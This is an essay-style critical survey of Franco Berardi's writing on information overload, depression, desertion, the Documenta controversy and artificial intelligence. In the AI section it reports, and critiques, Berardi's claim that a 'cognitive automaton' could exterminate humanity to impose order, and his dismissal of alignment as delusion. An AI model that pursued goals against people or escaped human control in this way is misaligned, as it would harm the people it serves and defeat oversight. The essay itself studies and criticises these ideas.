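Berardi attributed mental illness to information growing faster than people can process it. The infosphere, the environment of signals that reaches people, can grow without limit as machines get faster. He called this expanding environment cyberspace and contrasted it with cybertime, the time a person needs to notice, remember and imagine, which nobody can speed up very far. A subtitler who gets thirty messages a day can read them and decide which ones matter, but she can't do that with three hundred, even though any of them may offer the work that pays next month's rent. She keeps trying to attend to everything until her heart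 races and her breathing quickens. Berardi called this panic, a word that comes from the god Pan, whose name he linked to the Greek for "all". Depression follows when the overloaded person stops responding.

His 2009 book contrasts this with an older idea of alienation. Liverpool Biennial quoted the passage "Not silence but uninterrupted noise, not the red desert" in *Acceleration of the infosphere, psychopathology and the ambiguity of therapy*. *Red Desert* is Michelangelo Antonioni's 1964 film about an unhappy woman who wanders among the factories of Ravenna.

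The explanation is plausible, but Berardi hardly tested it. He wrote that panic and depression had become endemic, but gave no figures. He also noted that doctors had only recently begun to diagnose panic as a separate condition, which would by itself make it look more common. His second source for the argument, the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, traced depression to a different cause: a society that tells everybody to show initiative and become themselves, so that failure feels like a personal inadequacy. This can happen without any messages at all. If Ehrenberg is right, an insecure freelancer with an empty inbox is in more danger than a tenured professor with a full one. If overload does the damage, the professor should be in more danger. Berardi combined the two causes and never made this comparison.

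He also applied the mechanism to the economy, telling Fuller that the crisis of internet companies was the "consequence of this nervous breakdown". The wild prices investors had paid for firms without profits seem enough to explain it. Berardi makes a better argument in *la fabrique de l'infélicité* (2002), where he blames a clash between the unlimited output of networks and a limited market for attention, since a thousand websites could not all survive on the same few hours of their visitors' day.

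Smith suggests that depression might be a kind of slowdown or sabotage, a soul on strike. But depression often leaves people unable to face friends as well as work, whereas a striker can still enjoy the day off.

### The loss of the future

In 2001 Berardi was still optimistic that scientists, programmers and media workers would organise themselves through the internet and take control of their inventions. He told Fuller that eighty thousand people had demonstrated against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999 while three or four million had followed online, and that "all those people are the cognitariat".

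Ten years later, in *After the Future*, Berardi admitted that the movement had "changed nothing in the daily life of the masses". Its supporters had joined the largest demonstrations in history on 15 February 2003, but the invasion of Iraq went ahead. He attributed this failure to weak everyday solidarity, since people who march together but compete with each other during the working week have no support to rely on.

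Berardi also argued that the twentieth century had believed in the future and that this belief was over. He traced it from the Italian Futurists, who praised speed and machines in their manifesto of 1909, to punk's "No Future" in 1977. Capitalism depended on people expecting growth, and its revolutionary opponents expected growth too, but under different ownership. Berardi did not want to revive the belief. He wrote a "Manifesto of Post-Futurism" in praise of the present, and said that the century would have gone better without Lenin. His editors, Gary Genosko and Nicholas Thoburn, contrast him with Hardt and Negri, who thought that networked workers were becoming independent of capital, whereas in Berardi's account capital directs the network and the workers fall ill.

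Graeber had heard an early version at the Tate gallery in London in January 2008. Berardi told the audience that no effective political action remained except suicide, though he also said, "I hope that I am wrong." He defended this claim so cheerfully that Graeber did not know what to make of it.

The protests of 2011 lifted Berardi's mood. Van Weelden (2012) interviewed him in Barcelona that December for *Erotic Uprising, or the Schooling of the Body* and found him reconsidering his pessimism because people were meeting in squares again. In *The Uprising: On Poetry and Finance* (2012), he compared bankers with the Symbolist poets of the nineteenth century, arguing that finance had freed money from goods as the poets had earlier freed words from the things they name. He dated this change in money to 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. After that, he told van Weelden,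 the strongest party set the price. This exaggerates, since people have gone on comparing prices and exchanging currencies every day without gold.

Poetry was also his remedy. Readers keep finding meanings in a line of verse after they have understood it, whereas a price or a command has to mean one thing. Berardi hoped that this surplus of meaning could weaken debt's hold on people's imagination. The practical side of the remedy was "insolvency", a refusal to pay debts or feel guilty about them. His friends in Bologna printed vouchers with a request that supermarket cashiers hand over groceries until the "European Bank" paid the bearer a basic income. The vouchers work very well as a joke about debt, but a cashier who accepted one would have to explain it to the manager.

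### Conjunction and connection

*And: Phenomenology of the End* (2015) develops a contrast Berardi had already used at the Tate, between conjunction and connection. In conjunction, two people work out what they mean from tone, gesture and shared history. A friend who is told "I'm fine" may hear that something is the matter, but people often get each other's meaning wrong. In connection, two devices can exchange a message because both follow the same format, as when a website that asks for a postcode accepts a valid one and rejects everything else. Misunderstanding matters to Berardi because it makes people explain themselves and so come up with something new. He told The White Review that if two people understood each other perfectly, "the human creation is lost".

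Berardi feared that children who learned language from screens would acquire only the connective kind. But machines can transmit a message exactly and its readers can still disagree about what it means, as couples do over a text like "fine, do what you like."

His best-known evidence is a sentence about the generations that "learnt more words from a machine than from their mother". In *Precarious Rhapsody*, Berardi (2009) credited it to "the anthropologist Rose Golden" and dated it to 1975. He probably meant Rose Goldsen, an American sociologist who criticised television. A remark from 1975 cannot be about the children of the 1990s to whom he applied it, and he gave no word counts.

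Mary Brushe and colleagues later counted the words, in a study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2024. They followed 220 Australian families with children between one and three years old, who wore small recorders at home. More screen time was associated with less talk, most clearly at the age of three, when children heard about seven fewer words from adults for each extra minute of screen time. This supports a modest version of Berardi's worry, that screens crowd out some conversation. The researchers did not compare the words children learned from machines with those they learned from their mothers, and they did not measure empathy. Tired parents may also both talk less and switch on the television, which could explain part of the link.

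The White Review's interviewer asked Berardi whether all this was "just technophobic 'alarmism'". He replied that he was describing people younger than either of them, whose mothers were disappearing into precarious work that absorbed them day and night, while screens took their place. This is a fair answer to the charge of technophobia, because it shifts some of the blame from technology to working conditions. But he added no evidence to counter the charge of alarmism, and he left out fathers. Later in the interview he said that by irony he meant "don't believe me", since he could see only part of what was happening.

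The interview was about *Heroes: Mass Murder and Suicide* (2015), in which Berardi treated the Norwegian killer Anders Breivik, the gunman at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and the perpetrators of American school shootings as extreme cases of a common despair. He linked them to finance through what he called nihilism. A manufacturer has to make something useful, such as a table, to profit, whereas a financier can profit while useful things disappear, as he thought was happening in Greece and Italy. The killers are poor evidence for a general condition, because school shootings hardly ever happen in South Korea and Japan, which are at least as connected and competitive as the United States. Suicide, the book's other subject, suits the argument better because it is much more common.

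### Impotence, and the quarrel in Kassel

*Futurability* (2017) asks why nothing changes when so much is technically possible. Berardi distinguishes a possibility, which the present already contains, from the "potency", or energy, that people need to realise it. Power, for him, is whatever selects one possibility and excludes the others. Existing machines and knowledge might, for example, allow everybody to work far fewer hours, but exhausted and isolated people cannot bring that about. The scheme is clear enough, but it gives no way to tell a blocked possibility from a wish. In May 2017 he lectured in London on this "age of impotence".

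That July he resigned from the advisory panel of DiEM25, a European political movement, with an open letter to its co-founder Yanis Varoufakis about Europe's treatment of migrants. He then turned the argument into a poem, "Auschwitz on the Beach", for documenta 14, the contemporary art exhibition in Kassel, Germany. Finestre sull'Arte reported in *Auschwitz on the beach* that he would read it from the top of a six-metre cube, with music by Fabio Stefano Berardi and an image by the artist Dim Sampaio. One line, "Salt water has replaced Zyklon B", referred to the gas the Nazis used.

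Jewish organisations and politicians protested. Kassel's mayor called the plan a "horrible provocation", according to DW's *Documenta cancels 'Auschwitz on the Beach' performance* (2017). Charlotte Knobloch of the World Jewish Congress called it a "grotesque production", as Apollo reported in *Documenta 14 cancels controversial performance* (2017). On 22 August documenta cancelled the performance and announced a discussion and a reading of the poem instead.

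In *To documenta 14*, Varoufakis (2017) condemned the cancellation as censorship, but Berardi (2017) wrote in *Shame on Us* that he and the organisers had made the decision together. Before the discussion on 24 August, he visited the Sara Nussbaum Centre for Jewish life in Kassel and explained that he had meant the name of Auschwitz as a shield against its return. A member of the centre who looks after survivors described, in a breaking voice, how the title had affected them. Berardi conceded that he had no right to hurt people who had already suffered so much. That evening he told the audience that he still saw fascism coming back to Europe, tore up the poem and promised not to publish it.

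His political argument was that extermination plus racial discrimination equals Nazism. He pointed out that he could buy a ticket and fly to Lagos or Tunis, while people there could not do the same to come to Europe. This is strong evidence of discrimination, but the comparison is weaker on extermination, because the Nazis hunted people across a continent to kill them, while European governments were closing routes and letting people drown. At the centre, Eva Schulz-Jander, who ran a society for Christian–Jewish cooperation, offered him a closer comparison. She said that in 1938 Britain and the United States turned away German Jews, many of whom later died in the camps.

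### Breath and the virus

*Breathing: Chaos and Poetry* (2018) uses Eric Garner's last words, "I can't breathe", to describe a wider feeling of suffocation under too many signals. Garner, a black man, died in 2014 after a New York policeman put him in a chokehold. The book returns to the overload Berardi wrote about in 2001 and adds the idea of rhythm. A panicking person gasps because her breathing has fallen out of step with her surroundings, and Berardi hoped poetry could help people find a common rhythm. In May 2018 he gave a lecture in London titled "How to breathe inside the shitstorm".

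*The Third Unconscious* (2021), written during the Covid-19 pandemic, divides the history of the mind into three periods. In the first, Freud's patients suffered from what they had to repress. In the second, which Berardi associated with Deleuze and Guattari and with the networked economy, people suffered from too much stimulation and the pressure to express themselves. The third was only beginning. The virus had slowed the economy as no strike had, but it had also made people fear one another's breath and skin. Berardi left open whether that fear would last or whether the isolation would leave people longing for touch.

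## Desertion, the automaton and the essayist of today (2022–2026)

In December 2021 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that the American economy was recovering strongly, yet most Americans said it was doing badly. He suspected that rising prices had upset them. Berardi (2022) responded in *Resign*, "It's the psychology, stupid." He thought the pandemic had brought death closer and that people were asking why they should spend their lives on work that drained them and made no sense.

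Berardi called the mood "psycho-deflation", a general loss of energy and of appetite for other people's company. He thought most people in the West were fighting off depression with aggression, like the crowds around Donald Trump, but that others had withdrawn. Four and a half million Americans had left their jobs in what newspapers called the Great Resignation, and young people in China were "lying flat", taking easy, badly paid work or none at all. Berardi played on the word "resign", which means both to quit and to give up expecting things. With a hyphen, "re-sign" could also mean giving new meaning to pleasure or wealth. He hoped that people who gave up on careers would come round to a frugal and more equal life.

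The American figure gives this argument little support. Berardi dates it to the end of 2020, but it matches the number of people who quit in November 2021 alone, when employers also hired 6.7 million. Most of those who quit that year moved to other jobs, often for better pay. A workerist might have welcomed this as a sign of workers' strength, but it does not show that people had lost interest in money.

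### *Quit Everything*

Berardi started his book on desertion when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He explained its origin in two interviews from late 2023, published as Berardi and Vallelly, *Futurism without a Future*. He had asked himself what he would do if he lived in Kyiv. His father had fought the Nazis as a partisan, so his family's example was to fight. A Ukrainian friend, an anarchist artist who had left the country after local fascists attacked him, decided to go back and fight because a victory for Putin would be a victory for fascism everywhere. Berardi told him that a victory for Zelensky would also be a victory for fascism, and himself decided that the only thing to do was "to quit everything".

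Berardi's answer to the friend was bad. A person can refuse to kill without claiming that both sides are fascist. Some Ukrainian soldiers did wear Nazi symbols, as he said, but the Ukrainian far right had won about 2 per cent of the vote in the 2019 election, and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

Timeo published the book in Italian in April 2023 as *Disertate* ("Desert!"), and Repeater published it in English in 2024 as *Quit Everything: Interpreting Depression*. Berardi said it was "totally about depression". He started from Mark Fisher, a British critic and friend who had written about his own depression. Fisher had hoped for something from the world and been disappointed, but Berardi thought that many younger people had never had such hopes. One woman might apply for thirty jobs, hear nothing and sink into despair, while her younger sister never applies because she doesn't want a career. A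 doctor may find both listless and diagnose depression, but Berardi would say that the younger sister has withdrawn her desire, and that this makes sense in a world heading for war and climate collapse.

He then saw the same withdrawal almost everywhere. In *What Is (Not) to Be Done*, a November 2022 interview in Kunstkritikk, he counted as deserters half a million Russians who had fled the draft, young Italians who did not vote, and women across the northern hemisphere who were having fewer children. He also cited figures on the decline of sex from a book by the psychoanalyst Luigi Zoja, and suggested that desire had moved from bodies to signs on screens.

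These people have little in common. A Russian who drives to the Georgian border to avoid the army wants very much to live. Women in rich countries often say in surveys that they would have liked more children than they have. Their disappointment is closer to what happened to Fisher than to the sister's indifference.

### An illness or a choice?

The hardest case for Berardi's reading appears in his own book. *Resign* tells the story of Tommy Raskin, the son of an American congressman, who killed himself on the last day of 2020, aged twenty-five. "Forgive me, my illness won," he wrote in his last letter, and he asked his family to look after the animals and the global poor. Berardi adds that years of seeing his values humiliated had also worn Raskin down. That may be true, but Raskin called his condition an illness, and his letter is full of attachment to the world.

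Berardi did not deny that people were suffering. He told Kunstkritikk that he saw sadness and an "explosion of adolescent suicide", though he would not call it depression. He is more careful in his own presentation of the book, *QUIT EVERYTHING*, where he writes that depression "carries a message" that people should listen to in order to escape isolation and despair. This version is easier to accept, because somebody can be right about her job and also need a doctor. Berardi himself made collages during the pandemic, which he signed "Istubalz". The media theorist Geert Lovink saw them when he visited Berardi in Bologna in April 2022, and in *Mental Long Covid and the Techno-Social Unconscious*, Lovink (2022) described them as "art therapy to fight off depression".

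The Spanish writer Amador Fernández-Savater has been one of the book's warmest readers. In *A reflection on desertion*, he adopts the slogan "It is not depression, but desertion". But in the introduction to his *Conversación con Franco Berardi (Bifo)*, he calls the withdrawal of desire ambivalent, partly dejection and partly an escape from competition. This idea is more useful than the slogan, which leaves out the ambivalence.

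By 2025 Berardi had changed his diagnosis and said young people were prematurely senile, rather than depressed or consciously deserting. He argued that a mind ages with the amount of information it takes in, and that three-year-olds were already spending their days in front of phones. Yet he still called young people's behaviour desertion, which is hard to reconcile with senility because desertion implies a choice.

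### Who can afford to desert?

Kunstkritikk's interviewer asked Berardi whether desertion was a privilege, and whether it might be cowardly. A thousand migrants were then waiting on rescue ships that the Italian government would not let into port, and Berardi said he felt guilty for doing nothing, but that action seemed meaningless to him. He added, "I do not preach. To preach is not the philosopher's job." He said the philosopher interprets what people are already doing, but he did not explain how someone with rent to pay could desert.

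Fernández-Savater tries to answer the charge of privilege by drawing on the Argentine writer Diego Valeriano, who worked with street children on the edges of Buenos Aires. The children avoid the programmes that offer them workshops and bad jobs, and they survive through friendship and quick wits. Fernández-Savater concedes that this kind of desertion is too precarious to last, which seems to support the critics' charge.

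Berardi's claim to be only an interpreter does not fit the book very well either. Its Italian and English titles are both commands. When he presented it, he wrote "I praise this behavior" and called desertion the only conduct he considered "ethically acceptable and strategically rational". But in Berlin in 2025 he said desertion was not a political strategy.

Neil Vallelly asked Berardi whether people were withdrawing from politics as well as from desire. Berardi replied that politics, since Machiavelli, had meant governing reality by reason, and that this was over. The definition is too grand, because it leaves out the ordinary politics in which people stop a bad law or win a better contract. In June 2025 Italy held a referendum on four measures to protect workers and one to make it easier for migrants to become citizens. All five failed because only about 30 per cent of the electorate voted,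 and a referendum of this kind needs more than half. Berardi found the result depressing, but three years earlier he had said that young Italians were right not to vote.

His supporters have a better defence. In *Perché la diserzione*, De Petra (2023) introduced *Disertate* to an audience that December by recalling nearly two years in which everybody had been told to take sides, first over Ukraine and then over Palestine. He argued that refusing to take sides is itself "a form of conflict", and that its first use is to free people to think. This works as an account of how a peace movement might begin, but the movement would still need people to turn up and vote.

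### Chaos and the automaton

The same exhaustion underlies Berardi's account of artificial intelligence. He uses "chaos" to mean the overload described in his earlier books. He treats it as a relation between the infosphere and the slower brain, not something that exists in the world by itself. People who cannot keep up hand their decisions to procedures, protocols and programs, and soon cannot get through a day without them. Berardi calls the sum of these procedures the cognitive automaton.

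In *Unheimlich*, Berardi (2023) describes a spiral in which people build automatic systems to control chaos, and the systems and the chaos then reinforce each other. The German title means "uncanny" or, in the translation he prefers, "sinister". Share trading fits the idea well, though the example is not his. A human trader cannot follow prices that change thousands of times a second, so her bank buys a program that can. Rival banks do the same, prices move even faster, and the trader has even less chance of understanding them. On 6 May 2010, American shares plunged and regained most of the loss in little more than half an hour, and officials needed months to work out why.

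Factory machines replaced the worker's hands, but the owner still chose what to make. Berardi argues that AI takes over the choice of goals as well. He also separates intelligence, the ability to win a game, from consciousness, the ability to judge whether the game is worth playing. In business or war, consciousness can be a handicap. A lender who worries about evicting families may lose customers to one who leaves the decisions to software. This distinction is the best idea in the AI essays because it explains how people could lose control to systems that understand nothing. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim about goals. If only consciousness can judge goals, a machine without it can at most pick them blindly, and Berardi does not explain how it would acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

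In March 2023 he was cautious about timing, writing that "for the time being" AI had not gained the upper hand in history and that human dementia was still winning. Three months later he was much less cautious. In *The Completion*, Berardi (2023) responded to an open letter in which Elon Musk and many others had asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. He thought the pause was unrealistic because companies and states that compete, or fight, will adopt any technique that makes them stronger, and none of them can risk stopping first.

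He also dismissed alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, as a delusion. He argued that people have never agreed on ethics, so each system will carry the values of whoever built it, presented as universal. In practice, he argued, people will have to align themselves with the machines, as they do when they learn the steps a bank's software requires. This last observation is a good one, but the argument from disagreement is weaker, since people who disagree about religion and taxes can still agree that a program should not launch a missile on its own. Berardi himself worries about such a launch, and preventing it is one of the problems that alignment researchers are trying to solve.

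Berardi then argues that because the automaton's task is to impose order, and human drives keep disturbing that order, it might one day remove "the chaotic human factor" in the only way possible, "by terminating human society". He says competition drives the automaton's growth. That mechanism is real, but states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, so his conclusion that nobody can stop the process is too strong. He gives no mechanism for the extermination, only the image of a single military device that shoots its owner or infers that it should drop an atomic bomb. He does not explain how thousands of programs belonging to rival banks and armies would come to share one purpose, or why that purpose would be order. His own account of the spiral suggests that they would go on producing chaos.

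He may have felt this himself. The e-flux text closes with an old saying that the inevitable generally does not happen because the unpredictable intervenes. The version Berardi (2023) had published in the Spanish magazine Ctxt in May lacks the saying and closes with the end of human society.

Around the beginning of 2025, Berardi filled part of the gap with *Introduzione al secolo ventuno*, which presents Elon Musk as an agent of chaos whose destruction of public institutions clears the ground for the automaton. Berardi argues that digital life has "formatted" and synchronised most minds in rich countries, and that war, hunger and slave-like work will kill those who cannot adapt. This account is more definite, but human beings now do the killing. He writes that no political force can oppose this change because it is a mutation of the mind. But wars are decided on by governments, and soldiers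 and voters have sometimes forced governments to end them. He again ends by noting that nobody has yet abolished the unpredictable.

### The poet and the engineer

Both 2023 essays appear in *Chaos and the Automaton* (Berardi 2025), a 320-page selection of his work for e-flux, an international art platform whose journal he has written for since 2010. The University of Minnesota Press prints and distributes the book. On 13 June 2025 he discussed it with the editor Brian Kuan Wood at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt in Berlin, where he publicly renounced a hope he had held for most of his life.

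In *The poet and the engineer*, Berardi (2025) recalled that when he started writing for e-flux he still believed in "a marriage between the poet and the engineer". He had spent years working with engineers and thought they suffered from a split between their mathematical minds and their living bodies. He believed that poets would heal them and that together they would turn machines into a means of liberation, as Marx had imagined in the "Fragment on Machines". Berardi saw the Occupy protests of 2011 as the great attempt at this. "This attempt failed," he told the audience, adding that the poet does nothing, as usual, and that most of the engineers are working for Elon Musk.

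He blamed the loss of solidarity. Workers could once redirect technology, he said, because they knew they had common interests, and he stressed interests because he did not care about ideals. Now employers and the right had set workers against migrants. He cited the June referendum as proof, saying that 40 per cent of voters had supported Italian workers but refused the migrants. The official count put the total vote against easier citizenship closer to 35 per cent, still a large share in a vote called mainly by trade unions.

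Occupy was a poor test of the alliance between engineers and poets. Its protesters camped in squares and argued about banks, and few engineers could change a machine from there. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let it lapse. Other firms were willing to do such work, so the example does not refute Berardi's pessimism, but the engineers did act without poets to prompt them.

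Berardi kept some faith in artists, who he said could no longer improve the world but could tell the truth about it. He praised the Romanian director Radu Jude and remembered a visit to Bucharest, where his hosts had hung up an enormous banner reading "NO HOPE". One of them told him that if he had come with a new hope, he should go back to Bologna.

Eighteen months later he sounded less definitive. In Alteridad's *Occidente tiene los días contados* (2026), published on 6 December, Francesco Bedani of the publisher DeriveApprodi and Giuseppe Molinari, who runs the magazine Machina, asked him about youth revolts around the world. Berardi answered with Galileo's remark that it was too early to say what sunspots were, but they were certainly not pancakes. He guessed that the revolts were heading towards a huge desertion, which might leave independent communities dug in at the edges of a collapsing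 civilisation.

He then described three ways of living with automation. The first is to merge with the automaton and accept its rhythm, as transhumanists want. He thinks China has an advantage here because its culture sets nature and technology less sharply against each other. His example is a city planned around AI, which he calls Xian'an but which is probably Xiong'an, near Beijing. The second is to defend the human against full automation, either as Christians, in the spirit of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, or as late socialists. The third is for the people who do mental work to organise themselves and give technology other purposes, such as equality and respect for nature.

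He said he has long favoured self-organisation, which is the old marriage under another name, but he has practical doubts about it. Every attempt in recent decades has involved only a minority, and forty years of extreme capitalism have shaped technology itself, so changing who manages it may come too late. Panzieri had made much the same point about factory machines in 1961. "But I am a man of the twentieth century," Berardi added, and he said that century was a thousand miles away.

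Others on the Italian left are more willing to try. Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, largely shares Berardi's view of AI as an instrument of war and labour discipline, but backs data cooperatives and networks that users run themselves. He calls such experiments "fragile, partial, interstitial". Berardi would probably accept that description, and his work in free radio and street television suggests that he would once have joined such experiments.

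### After Gaza

*Pensare dopo Gaza* ("Thinking after Gaza") came out in February 2025, and an English version, *Thinking Gaza: An Essay on Ferocity*, followed in 2026. In *Thinking Gaza*, Berardi proposes to draw a map of the abyss while falling into it. He understands civilisation as the attempt to make language prevail over instinct. He argues that this attempt has failed for good, and that what remains of civilisation is a more sophisticated ability to kill. In the extract published in Nazione Indiana's *Bifo, pensando dopo Gaza* (2025), he calls the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 a pogrom, like those that Jews suffered in Europe and those that armed settlers have carried out against Palestinians in the West Bank. He describes Israel's response as cruelty and ferocity, and hopes that people born in this century will find a way to "desert history".

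Nazione Indiana's introduction recommends the book to everyone, whatever they think of its author. Berardi declares that universal reason has failed beyond repair, but he condemns the killing of Israelis and of Palestinians by the same standard, which he needs to be universal.

The most serious criticism concerns his comparisons with Nazism, and it is older than these books. In *BIFO BERARDI on Political Impotence and the Rise of Global Silicon Valley*, Grozdanic wrote in the introduction to an interview that "Auschwitz on the Beach" had looked like "Holocaust revisionism in the name of a good cause", and that such leaps distort history. In 2017 Berardi had listened to people who were hurt by that title and torn up the poem. In his later essay on Musk, he wrote that Israeli soldiers perform the same function as the SS, however different they are in appearance and politics. Grozdanic's objection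 applies fully to this comparison, which Berardi does not need in order to describe the destruction of Gaza.

### Newsletters, interviews and silence

Much of his recent writing appears first on Substack, where he started the newsletter *Il disertore* ("The Deserter") in March 2024. It passed a thousand subscribers within about a month. In *How Will We Survive?*, Berardi (2024) said the newsletter came from "intellectual desperation" and that he wanted it to be a point of reference for people who were running away.

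In October 2026 the Spanish site Zona de Estrategia published *Entre el humo de un incendio que no hemos provocado* (Berardi, 2026), an essay on that autumn's protests against rearmament in southern Europe. In it Berardi recalls 7 December 1976, when police in Milan detained him during a riot and he spent the hours recording his fellow detainees on Radio Alice's tape machine. He writes that his generation had expected knowledge and technology to free people from wage labour, but that a minority expropriated both for profit. The tone is warmer than in Berlin. He says that where there is danger there is "sometimes, not always" rescue.

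In Berlin he had also announced, "this is the last time that I speak in public." He explained that every time he spoke, he had to choose between saying something hopeful and telling the truth. He kept giving interviews. Rios (2025), in *Humanity will not survive this century*, interviewed him for the Portuguese daily *Público* less than two months later, and in September he recommended desertion again in Typesetter's *My suggestion is* (2025), an interview for Chinese readers. But he seems to have kept his word about not speaking on stage. The introduction to Wood's *Kaos ve otomat* (2026), an October 2026 Turkish translation of the Berlin conversation, still calls it his last in public. He stayed away from that autumn's protests in Milan because he has a lung disease and cannot breathe tear gas.
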